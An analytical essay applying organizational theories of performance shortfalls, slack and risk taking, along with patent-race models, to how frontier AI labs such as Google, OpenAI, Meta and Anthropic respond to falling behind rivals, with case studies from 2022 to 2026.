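Each team had 60 seconds to solve as many of 70 number puzzles as possible. Each puzzle was a row of digits, all of them 1, 4 or 9. The solver compared the first two digits. If they matched, the result was that same digit, and if they differed, it was the third one, so 1 and 4 gave 9. The solver then compared that result with the next digit and continued to the seventh result, which was the answer. Nobody told the teams that the second result always equaled the seventh, so anyone who noticed could stop after two comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues treated getting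 faster at the official method as local search and finding the hidden rule as distant search.

The teams played three rounds with ten-minute breaks. Some teams learned only their own scores. After each round, the others also heard, regardless of their actual scores, that their performance was poor and that most other teams had solved all 70 puzzles. By the end, 28% of the teams that knew only their own scores had found the rule, compared with 87% of the teams told they were behind.

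The first figure suggests that some people search widely without being told that they trail anyone, although these teams had also set themselves targets and may have missed them. The second figure is weaker support than it seems for the idea that a social shortfall pushes people toward distant search, because teams learned from the same message that they were behind and that all 70 puzzles could be solved in a minute. That speed is practically impossible with the official method, and participants said afterward that they had concluded other teams must either be cheating or have found a pattern. An optimizer would have drawn the same conclusion and searched for the pattern too.

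AI labs face the same ambiguity because a rival's much better model makes a lab's position look worse and is also evidence that a better method exists. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling some teams that a faster method exists without telling them that they are behind.

The experiment also required teams to give up very little for distant search. They used part of a break to look for a pattern, whereas a lab that pursues a new method gives up computing power it could have used elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues could observe only successful searches. One participant whose team never found the rule had suspected a pattern and said so, but the team decided to help each other go faster instead. Labs probably have many people like this participant, and whether their ideas are seriously tested may depend on what their colleagues think the problem is.

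### Research spending after a shortfall

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly measured search by R&D intensity, or research and development spending as a share of sales. Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, studied shipbuilding firms. In his model, firms that perform poorly spend more on research to find a remedy, and their managers become more willing to launch the resulting innovations. As he expected, the better the shipbuilders performed, the less they spent on research relative to sales and the fewer innovations they launched.

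Searching and taking risks are separate steps in this model. Greve's *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003), a companion study of Japanese shipbuilders, applied the same distinction to investment in production assets, with a shortfall both starting the search and raising tolerance for risk. A lab could search without taking the risk if, for example, its researchers found a promising new architecture but its managers declined to use it for the next flagship model.

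Chen and Miller's 2007 study of US manufacturers, as Gentry and Shen summarize it, similarly found that firms raised R&D intensity when performance fell below their aspirations and reduced it when performance exceeded them. *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior* (Chen, 2008) also examined the role of expectations, using data on US manufacturers from 1980 to 2001. Firms that had missed their target searched more intensively if they expected to miss it again the next year, and less intensively if they expected to recover. For a lab, this suggests that the same ten-point gap could have very different effects depending on which models are in development, since a lab that has nearly finished a strong model has little reason to look for anything else.

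It is less clear whether firms that are behind or firms that are ahead change more. According to a summary of Greve's 2003 book, *Organizational learning from performance feedback*, high performers quickly reduce innovation while low performers increase it only slowly. If AI labs behaved like this, the main effect of a race would be to reduce innovation by the leader rather than to increase it among labs that are behind. The meta-analysis by Blettner and colleagues, which covers many kinds of response and only comparisons with other firms, suggests the opposite. Firms responded more the further they fell below others (the average correlation between performance and response was −0.084), but there was no clear relationship for firms performing above others (0.007).

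A correlation of −0.084 is small. It accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in how firms respond, so it is little help in predicting a single lab's next move. It is also an average across studies whose results differ widely. Blettner and colleagues estimate that in most settings the underlying correlation lies between −0.338, a sizable effect in the predicted direction, and 0.171, a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

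Other reviews also find that the response depends heavily on circumstances. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combines 263 estimates from 156 studies and finds effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the type of aspiration, the firm's age and ownership, and whether the study measured search or actual change. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) reviews 113 studies and also attributes much of the conflict in results to differences in conditions and in the actions measured. The size of the shortfall is one such condition, since some studies find that research spending falls again when the shortfall becomes very large.

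### When a shortfall cuts research

Gentry and Shen found that missing a target had the opposite effect among 2,539 US manufacturing firms between 1979 and 2005. Firms whose earnings per share fell further below financial analysts' average forecast spent less on research the next year. The estimated coefficient was −0.31, so a firm that earned half of what analysts had forecast would reduce its research spending by about 0.15 percentage points of sales.

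Gentry and Shen attribute this to managers' interests. Executives who miss a forecast can lose money or their jobs, and cutting research raises next year's earnings, while the damage to revenue comes much later. The result also fits the claim that firms search close to the symptom. When the symptom is low earnings, the nearest remedy is to cut a cost that customers will not notice soon. Firms that beat the forecast also cut research, though by less, possibly because they expected analysts to demand more of them the following year.

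The effect was weaker in firms that more analysts followed, which Gentry and Shen attribute to closer monitoring. The coefficient was −0.30 at average coverage and rose by about 0.03 with each additional analyst, so it would reach zero with roughly ten more analysts than average. The largest technology companies attract far more attention than a typical manufacturer, and investors watch their AI spending closely, so the cut may not occur at these companies.

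Still, the finding shows why it matters which target a company has missed. A low benchmark score is a reason to spend more on research, while disappointing earnings may be a reason to spend less. An AI developer inside a large public company can face both pressures in the same quarter.

### What a research budget cannot show

R&D spending measures how much a firm searches, but not how far its search goes from current practice. A lab that doubles its budget to run the same recipe at twice the scale looks the same in these data as one that spends the extra money on an untried architecture. The studies therefore give some support to the claim that shortfalls lead to more search, but very little to the claim that firms search locally first.

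In a 2018 review of research on problemistic search, Posen, Keil, Kim and Meissner argued more broadly that most studies relate a shortfall to some later change without examining the process in between. Such a study cannot show whether managers diagnosed the problem correctly, which remedies they considered, or whether they searched at all. For example, the change may have happened because a new chief executive carried out a plan that predated the shortfall.

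In *Where to Search?*, Greve (2018) pointed out that most studies use goals too broad to suggest any particular remedy. Low profitability could equally justify a new product, a merger or fewer staff, so it gives little reason to expect an increase in the one activity a researcher measures. To explain where firms search, Greve proposed that they may search broadly, consult several goals, follow whoever has power, rely on cognitive biases, or respond to events in their environment.

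A composite benchmark index is also a broad goal. A lab that drops from second to fifth on it learns that something is wrong but not what, and any team can offer an explanation. A poor score on a coding test leaves far fewer plausible explanations. This may be one reason labs under pressure describe their problem as a specific weakness even when they have lost ground overall.

### Three emergencies, 2022–2025

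In several well-documented cases, AI companies have treated a rival's progress as an emergency. Journalists learned of these cases mostly from leaked memos and anonymous employees, so their accounts are better evidence of what the companies did than of why they did it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved staff from their usual work to AI products. Google was responding more to a feared loss than an actual one, since people might start asking a chatbot instead of searching. Its first product in response was Bard, a chatbot announced in February 2023 and built on LaMDA, a language model Google had already presented in 2021. A factual mistake in Bard's promotional material contributed to a one-day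 fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In April, Google made a larger change by merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined unit developed the Gemini models.

This order, with an existing model first and a reorganization later, matches the theory. The feared loss of search customers largely did not happen, at least not to Bing, Google's most obvious competitor. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023, and three and a half years later Bing had 4.5% of worldwide search, according to *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026).

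Meta reorganized its AI operations in 2025 after the disappointing reception of Llama 4. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in that family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The company then looked well beyond its existing teams for help. In June it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited researchers from rivals with very large pay offers. By July, according to the *New York Times*, leaders of the new unit were discussing whether to abandon Behemoth and develop a closed model instead. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the unit but spared the small group that Wang had assembled to build the next models.

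Of the three emergencies, Meta's looks most like distant search after a failed local remedy. The Scale deal was large in dollars but smaller relative to the company, costing about a fifth of what Meta spent on data centers and other capital investment that year.

OpenAI declared its own code red at the beginning of December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. In a memo obtained by The Information and the *Wall Street Journal*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. To free people for this, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, which prepares a daily briefing for the user. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the model had been in development for many months,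 so the code red cannot have been why OpenAI built it, although the extra staff may have helped finish it.

OpenAI responded to its emergency by putting aside newer and less certain projects to improve ChatGPT, which already had hundreds of millions of users. This raised the company's stake in ChatGPT but probably reduced the outcome risk of its work as a whole, since improvements in speed and reliability are fairly predictable. Banerjee and colleagues saw something similar in the teams they studied. When told they were behind, more teams looked for a radically different method, but their searches also seemed to become more alike. The researchers concluded that a common mandate makes search more productive if managers have chosen the right problem. If OpenAI's weakness had been its underlying models, faster answers would not have closed the gap.

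### Google's catch-up effort in 2026

Gemini 3 brought Google level with its rivals in November 2025. In February 2026, according to Dias, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The lead lasted a few weeks. In April, as Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Reuters). In a memo the same month, Brin wrote more specifically that Google urgently had to catch up with Claude in agentic coding, programming work that a model carries out over many steps.

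Google's first remedies stayed close to that symptom. It formed a "strike team" for coding and changed the model's training data. Neither fixed the problem in time for June, when Google had promised to release its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Dias, Bloomberg reported in mid-July that the model's coding was still below the company's goals and that the new training data had disappointed. By August the model was two months late.

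The company then made wider changes. On August 5 it announced that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would become the unit's chair and hand its management to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Several nontechnical teams moved from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Brin meanwhile pressed for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human intervention. Pichai told investors that work on Gemini 4 would include Google's most ambitious pre-training run yet. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, so this remedy expanded something Google already did. Technically, only recursive self-improvement was clearly far from current practice.

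The sequence from data to reorganization fits the theory, but the reorganization also had earlier causes. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the development of Gemini for more than a year, and Google had been reducing DeepMind's independence since it bought the laboratory in 2014. The missed release dates may have been an occasion for a change that some executives already wanted. That would be an example of the bias that Cyert and March described, and of Greve's suggestion that power can direct a search.

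People at Google also disagreed about the cause of the shortfall. Those who changed the training data assumed that the data were the problem. Four of Cai's sources blamed long-standing structural difficulties. Google's cloud executives had a dispute with DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips and expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the dispute. According to Dias, Reuters also reported that limited computing capacity and disputes between the people running different parts of Gemini had left coding short of resources.

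A company can fall short on one goal while another part of it does very well, as Google's handling of its chips shows. Google rents chips to other AI developers, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending $200 billion over five years on Google's cloud and chips. In the second quarter of 2026, the cloud division's revenue grew by 82% to $24.8 billion. Dias argues that a company that had to win the AI race would have kept more chips for its own models, and that Google preferred the certain revenue. He concedes that he does not know how the allocation meetings went. But if each division has its own target, as Cyert and March expected, the cloud division would have had no shortfall and little reason to give up chips to fix DeepMind's shortfall.

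What Google dropped is harder to establish. Hassabis had run a wider range of research projects than Google's rivals did, and DeepMind had once encouraged employees to pursue side projects. At the staff meeting after the reshuffle, employees were told to regain the lead in models. In a public letter, Pichai also told DeepMind to concentrate on areas that still needed improvement, according to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (Xiao, 2026). Yet Google released speech, video, music and robotics models between July and September, so it had not reduced its work to one product. The product that most clearly suffered was Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had still not released by September 22.

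Some of the more exploratory research left the company. Gemini's two original technical leaders departed in August to help found a startup, which Xiao identifies as Discovery Loop, that aims to use AI to automatically solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet became a founding investor, and Google's cloud division supplies the computing power. Google kept a stake in distant search while its own laboratory concentrated on the shortfall, which differs from the simple sequence in which a firm moves from local to distant search.

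Kavukcuoglu said in September that Gemini 4 was close to release (*Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, The Information). In early October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a race between three labs, with Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Google later announced that Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index. This recovery does not show that the August reorganization worked, because Pichai was already describing the large pre-training run in July. Google may have closed the gap by scaling up pre-training, a familiar method.

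## Spare resources and when a shortfall leads to caution

Google could plan its most ambitious pre-training run while its flagship model was months late, partly because Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses bring in so much money. A developer without such income might have responded to the same delay by cutting costs. The behavioral theory attributes this difference to slack, the resources an organization has beyond what it needs to operate and retain its members.

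Cash is the most flexible kind of slack. Unused borrowing power is also slack, though lenders may offer little to a developer that makes no profit. An AI lab may also have computing power not assigned to any product or training run, and staff with spare time. One kind of slack cannot always replace another quickly. A lab with billions in the bank may still wait months for chips, and may have nobody free to design experiments for the idle chips it already has.

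### How slack helps and hinders search

In slack search, people use spare resources to try ideas that they could not justify as a remedy for any current problem. MIT ILP's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* gives two well-known examples. 3M traces the Post-it Note to a 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google credits its own 20% rule with Gmail. Both are success stories told by the companies themselves, and they leave out the hours that produced nothing.

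Slack also reduces the pressure to search. A lab with plenty of chips can make up for an inefficient training method by running it longer, and may never look for a better one. Nohria and Gulati's *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997) describes a long dispute between theorists who think slack encourages useful experiments and those who think it weakens incentives and funds wasteful research.

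Both sides could be right at different levels of slack. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that innovation first rises with slack and then falls, because people experiment more but managers become less strict about which projects continue. Their results from 264 departments of two multinational corporations supported the predicted rise and fall.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that every 10% of a lab's computing power left spare is enough for ten experiments, and that managers become less strict as spare computing power grows, so a smaller share of the experiments is worth running. With 10% spare, the lab runs ten experiments, of which nine are worthwhile. With 50% spare, it runs 50, of which 25 are worthwhile. With 80% spare, it runs 80, of which only 16 are worthwhile.

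Some later tests find the same curve, while others find that research spending keeps rising with spare staff and equipment, especially in firms that also have spare cash. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measure, since a rich firm can spend more on research without inventing more. Successful inventions also bring in money, so slack may be a result of innovation as well as a cause. Goldfarb, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, trace the conflicting findings to how people choose to use their free time. A researcher with a free week might develop a difficult idea properly, or pursue a weak one because the time isn't needed for anything else.

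No one has established where the peak lies for an AI lab, or whether any lab has passed it.

### The aspiration level and the survival point

Slack also affects how a lab responds to a shortfall, because it keeps the lab further from failure. James March and Zur Shapira developed this idea from research on how executives think about risk. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that managers pay little attention to estimated probabilities and a great deal to critical performance targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks, which they see as part of the job, and gambling.

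In 1992 March and Shapira proposed the shifting-focus model, in which managers have two reference points, an aspiration level and a survival point. The organization fails if its performance or resources fall below the survival point. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk the further results fall below it, while those who focus on the survival point take less risk as they approach it.

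The prediction therefore depends on which point managers focus on. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, assumed that managers focus on the closer one. Larger resources lower the survival point because a rich firm can endure more bad years.

Suppose two labs each score 52 on a benchmark and aim for 60. The first has a wealthy parent and could stay in business with a score as low as 20, while the second would lose its funding below 48. The first lab is 8 points from its target and 32 from failure, so its managers think about the target. The second is only 4 points from failure. If both scores drop to 50, the first lab takes more risk and the second takes less, although both are 10 points short of the target.

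Under this rule, attention switches halfway between the two points, at 40 for the first lab and 54 for the second. The second lab would become bolder as its score fell from 60 to 54, and more cautious as it fell further. A researcher who fitted a single straight line to its behavior might find no effect.

### Prospect theory and threat rigidity

Two older theories make simpler predictions. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and often take risks to avoid a loss. In one of their hypothetical choices, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. Management scholars have extended this to firms by treating a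 result below target as a loss.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the opposite in 1981. According to their threat-rigidity hypothesis, a threat causes stress and anxiety, so people consider less information and become less flexible. They avoid risk partly because they don't think of risky options, whereas managers in the shifting-focus model may see those options clearly and reject them as too dangerous.

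The theories differ most in their predictions for an organization close to failure. They also suggest different effects of new funding, though the effects in the last column below are inferences from each theory's mechanism.

| Theory | Below target, failure distant | Below target, failure near | New funding when failure is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | More risk | More risk | Little change while results stay below the reference point |
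| Threat rigidity | Less risk if managers feel threatened | Less risk | More options considered as the threat eases |
| Shifting focus | More risk as the shortfall grows | Less risk as failure approaches | More risk as attention returns to the target |

When Audia and Greve reviewed the field evidence, they found only six studies showing that performance below target affected firms' risk taking. In four, firms took more risk as performance fell, and in the other two they took less, contrary to the researchers' predictions.

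Experiments support the claim that attention affects risk taking. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) reports four randomized studies. When participants focused on an aspiration level, they chose the risky option more often below it than above it, and when they focused on survival the pattern reversed. When resources were scarce, participants took more risk if they focused on the aspiration level than if they focused on survival, and the difference grew as resources became scarcer. Because Ross assigned the focus at random, the results show that attention can change choices, but they do not show why managers in a real company focus on one or the other.

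### Eleven Japanese shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested the idea on 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges. Their data cover 1974 to 1995 and contain 178 observations, each describing one company in one year. One of the 11 companies failed during the period and another left the stock market.

Audia and Greve studied factory expansion as the risky decision. Expansion was risky because shipyard equipment is specialized and hard to move, the companies guaranteed their workers lifetime employment, and demand for ships fluctuated widely. A company that expanded just before a slump could not easily reverse the decision. They measured expansion first by growth in the value of each firm's machinery, then by a broader index based mainly on machinery, other physical assets and the number of workers.

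The study compared each firm's profitability with two targets, the firm's own recent results and the average of the other firms. It measured resources by number of employees, which ranged from 538 to 78,104. In the estimates for performance below the firm's own past results, a positive number means that a larger shortfall reduced expansion, and a negative number means that it increased expansion.

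| Outcome | Profit measure | Smallest firm | Largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Return on equity | 0.74 | −2.67 |
| Machinery | Return on assets | 3.99 | −14.81 |
| Overall expansion | Return on equity | 1.30 | −1.27 |
| Overall expansion | Return on assets | 4.22 | −6.25 (not statistically significant) |

The first row implies that a return on equity ten percentage points below target left the smallest firm with about 7% less machinery than if it had met the target, and the largest firm with about 31% more. When Audia and Greve ignored firm size, these opposite responses partly canceled out. Shortfalls then had no significant effect on machinery, and they reduced overall expansion, contrary to the usual prediction of the behavioral theory.

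The firm size at which the response changes direction depends on the outcome studied. With return on equity as the performance measure, the estimated size is about 1,600 employees for machinery and about 6,600 for overall expansion. Neither number is much use for AI labs, where a few hundred people can control billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Audia and Greve still found the difference between small and large firms after controlling for operating cash flow, which they did in case small firms were cautious only because they lacked cash. Expansion significantly increased small firms' debts and the share of their cash that went to interest, but had no such effect in large firms. Expansion was therefore more dangerous for small firms, and an optimizing manager who wanted to avoid bankruptcy might have made the same choices. The study shows that resources change the response to a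 shortfall, but it cannot show that attention was the reason.

Size is also an imperfect measure of slack. The larger shipbuilders were much more diversified. Audia and Greve controlled for diversification but did not test whether diversified firms respond differently to a shortfall. The sample had only 11 companies, so the result for large firms depends on a handful of them.

Performance relative to rivals had no significant effect on either outcome. Audia and Greve suggest that managers thought their yards were too different from others to compare. They contrast the yards with radio stations, which are more alike. An earlier study by Greve had found that rivals' performance strongly affected radio stations. Frontier labs may be more like radio stations, since they sell similar products and share benchmarks.

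Expanding a factory is more like building data centers than trying an unfamiliar architecture. It commits more resources to a familiar activity, so it mainly increases the amount at risk. On research, Audia and Greve note that in Greve's earlier study of shipbuilders, firms below target increased research funding as performance fell but did not launch more innovations. A shortfall can therefore lead to more search without more risk taking.

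### Wanting to take risks and being able to

A shortfall can increase a firm's motivation to take a risk while reducing its ability to do so. *Motivation and Ability*, a later study of risk taking by underperforming firms, has this distinction in its title. A lab that has lost customers may be more eager to try a new architecture but have less money for the training run and fewer researchers willing to stay. Those shortages could be enough to explain why it avoids bold projects, even if its managers are neither thinking rigidly nor focused on survival.

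Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) distinguish change that consumes resources from change that frees them. Buying a startup and selling a division are both major changes, but only the sale brings in cash. Researchers who count both as "risk taking" could mistake a company that is cutting back for one that is taking more risk.

How an AI lab spends new money may help tell the explanations apart. A lab that lacks only the ability to make the bold bet should make it soon after the money arrives, while a lab whose managers have stopped considering unfamiliar options may spend the money on more of what it already does.

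### Developers' finances in 2026

The usual contrast is between developers with a profitable parent company and those that depend on new investment. Results for the third quarter of 2026 show that the difference in slack can be large, but also that a developer without a parent company can have plenty.

| | Alphabet (parent of Google) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
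| Operating profit or loss | $40.6 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |
| Recent sale of shares | $84.8 billion | $81.3 billion | About $11 billion secured |

Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales through partners differently, so their revenues are not strictly comparable.

Alphabet has less slack than its operating profit suggests. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the quarter and had a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, meaning it spent more cash than its operations brought in. In June it had announced the share sale to help pay for its AI expansion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. Still, a disappointing Gemini model would not put Alphabet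 out of business.

OpenAI is in a different position. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's revenue grew by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay and that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Relative to revenue, the adjusted loss shrank from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar.

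Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for.

Anthropic has no profitable parent either, but it has far more money available. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its initial public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If slack determines how a lab reacts to falling behind, Anthropic should currently behave more like one of the large shipbuilders than its lack of a parent would suggest.

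Long contracts for computing power could change this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion counting leased chips. It owes much of this money even if its customers use little of the computing, and many of those customers can leave at short notice. A fall in demand would therefore reduce its cash while leaving it with idle chips. Researchers might then have more computing power for unplanned experiments just as managers began to worry about the company's survival.

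### When investors decide who survives

A shipbuilder fails when it can no longer pay its debts. An AI developer that loses money can continue for years if investors keep covering the losses, so its survival point depends partly on investors' beliefs about its future. That point can shift suddenly if investors change their minds, even if the developer's models and costs stay the same.

OpenAI's latest funding round gives some idea of the difficulty. In September the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December. It would use up $11 billion in about three months at the rate forecast in Radar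 Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). But OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds, so this calculation is a poor guide to how long it could last.

The trouble with the round may be a missed aspiration rather than a threat to OpenAI's survival. People familiar with the plans described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). To apply the shifting-focus model, an observer would need to know whether OpenAI's managers agree with that description.

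Investors can also raise the survival point until it is close to the aspiration level. Suppose a lab scores 52 and has the two methods from the earlier example. Refining its current method will add 2 to 4 points, while an untried method has a one-in-five chance of adding 15. If investors will keep funding the lab at any score of 54 or more, refinement guarantees survival. If they require 60, refinement can't raise the score enough, so the lab's only chance is the untried method.

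The shifting-focus model assumes that a firm near failure can protect itself by avoiding risk. That assumption fails when investors demand a large improvement. A lab concerned only with survival would then gamble, as some optimizing models also predict for a laggard.

Investors' aspiration levels may be higher than the lab's. Someone who buys shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and hopes to triple the money needs the company to be worth $3.75 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. Steady progress in third place might satisfy the staff but not that investor. An investor who owns shares in several labs can also withstand the failure of one more easily than its employees, who have fewer ways to spread their risk.

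Lenders and cloud suppliers mainly want a lab to pay its bills, and they gain little from a breakthrough. A lab that owes them a lot may face pressure to be cautious while its shareholders want a bold bet. The lab could also save money by cutting safety work, so financial caution does not necessarily reduce safety risk.

A wealthy parent company does not entirely remove the problem, because the parent can close or reorganize a laboratory even when it is in no danger itself. The laboratory's managers may therefore pay more attention to their own unit's survival than to Alphabet's cash.

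### Three companies that left the frontier

In 2024 three startups that had trained their own large models gave up much or all of that work, and each chose a deal with a much richer company. Prospect theory would suggest that companies in their position would take a last gamble instead, such as raising as much money as possible for one very large training run.

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the startup's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. The startup turned to selling AI services to businesses.

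Adept was developing AI agents that could operate other software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and part of its team, and licensed some of its technology. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models, so it decided to concentrate on agents.

Two months later Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Google also licensed the company's technology, in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more, alongside its own.

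Adept's explanation fits the shifting-focus model best, because it linked the company's retreat to the difficulty of paying for the next models. Inflection is a less obvious case. It had raised a large sum only nine months before its deal, and less than two weeks before the deal it had released a model that it described as close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. If Inflection was near a survival point, the danger came from the cost of future training runs and Pi's lack of revenue, which benchmark scores would not have shown.

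Threat rigidity fits the deals less well. People who could not think of anything new would probably have continued with the same plan, but these companies changed their business, their leadership and their source of models within weeks. The changes freed resources and gave investors a fairly certain return, so they were drastic but carried little outcome risk.

An optimizing firm could also have sold, since selling is sensible if the next training run costs more than the expected gain. The buyers also offered attractive terms. The founders may not have been retreating either, since Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders, with access to far more computing power than Character.AI could have bought.

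The three startups are also a biased sample, because they attract attention as companies that left. A developer that took a large risk and succeeded would now look like any other successful lab, and one that failed may have closed with little notice. A fairer test would start with every developer that was behind in early 2023, record each one's cash and computing power, and compare how much they risked on their next models.

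## What patent-race models predict for leaders and laggards

In many patent-race models, a laggard cuts its effort or quits once its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost. This discouragement effect may be simply why the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left the frontier. It is roughly the opposite of problemistic search, in which a shortfall makes a firm try harder. But in other patent-race models the follower works harder than the leader, or gambles, so a laggard's response is not an easy test of whether it is optimizing.

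### Races in which nobody can be ahead

In the earliest models, by Glenn Loury (1979) and by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of making the discovery. If a lab's current spending gives it a 2% chance of a breakthrough each month, then after three years without one, its chance next month is still 2%, the same as for a rival that started yesterday and spends as much. Economists call such races memoryless. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

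Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives a formula that covers both memoryless races and others. The benefit of a little more research is

λ × (P − V) + K

P is the value of the prize, V is the value of still being in the race, and λ measures how much extra research raises the chance of an immediate discovery. K is the value of the lasting knowledge the research produces. In a memoryless race, K is zero and V does not depend on anyone's past work, so identical firms always do the same amount of research.

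Even here, an aspiration-driven lab could behave differently from an optimizer that knew the odds. Three years without a breakthrough would put the lab below its target, and it would look for another approach, while the optimizer would change nothing. Real labs do not know the odds, though, and three years without a breakthrough are some evidence that the 2% estimate was too optimistic.

### Why a laggard may give up

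Fudenberg and colleagues assumed instead that experience raises a firm's chance of success. In their first model, two firms do research at the same fixed speed and one starts slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both. The later firm then drops out at once, however short its delay, although it might have won by luck. The argument works backward from a later stage of the race:

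1. If both firms continue, their monthly chances of success rise. Eventually a firm's prospects become good enough that it will continue whatever the other does.
2. The firm with the head start reaches that point first.
3. From then on the follower can expect only losses, so it quits.
4. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small lead. It occurs only if the follower cannot overtake the leader's experience. If research has two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a finished design, a follower can leapfrog the leader by completing the first stage early.

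In an invented example of the laggard's choice, the prize is worth 100 and the interest rate is 1% a month. The second stage costs 2 a month, and each firm in it has a 5% monthly chance of winning. A firm alone in that stage expects to make (5 − 2)/(0.01 + 0.05) = 50. If both firms are in it, each expects 3/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 27. A laggard still in the first stage, with a 5% monthly chance of completing it, has an expected gain of about 1.4 a month before costs. It stays if the first stage costs 1 a month and quits if it costs 2.

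Leapfrogging is also possible when firms observe each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, ε-preemption returns, and even a tiny lead drives the follower out. Frontier labs keep their strongest models unreleased for a time and regularly overtake one another, so a small lead is unlikely to drive any of them out. The market has also supported several labs at once, contrary to the assumption that only one firm's research can be profitable.

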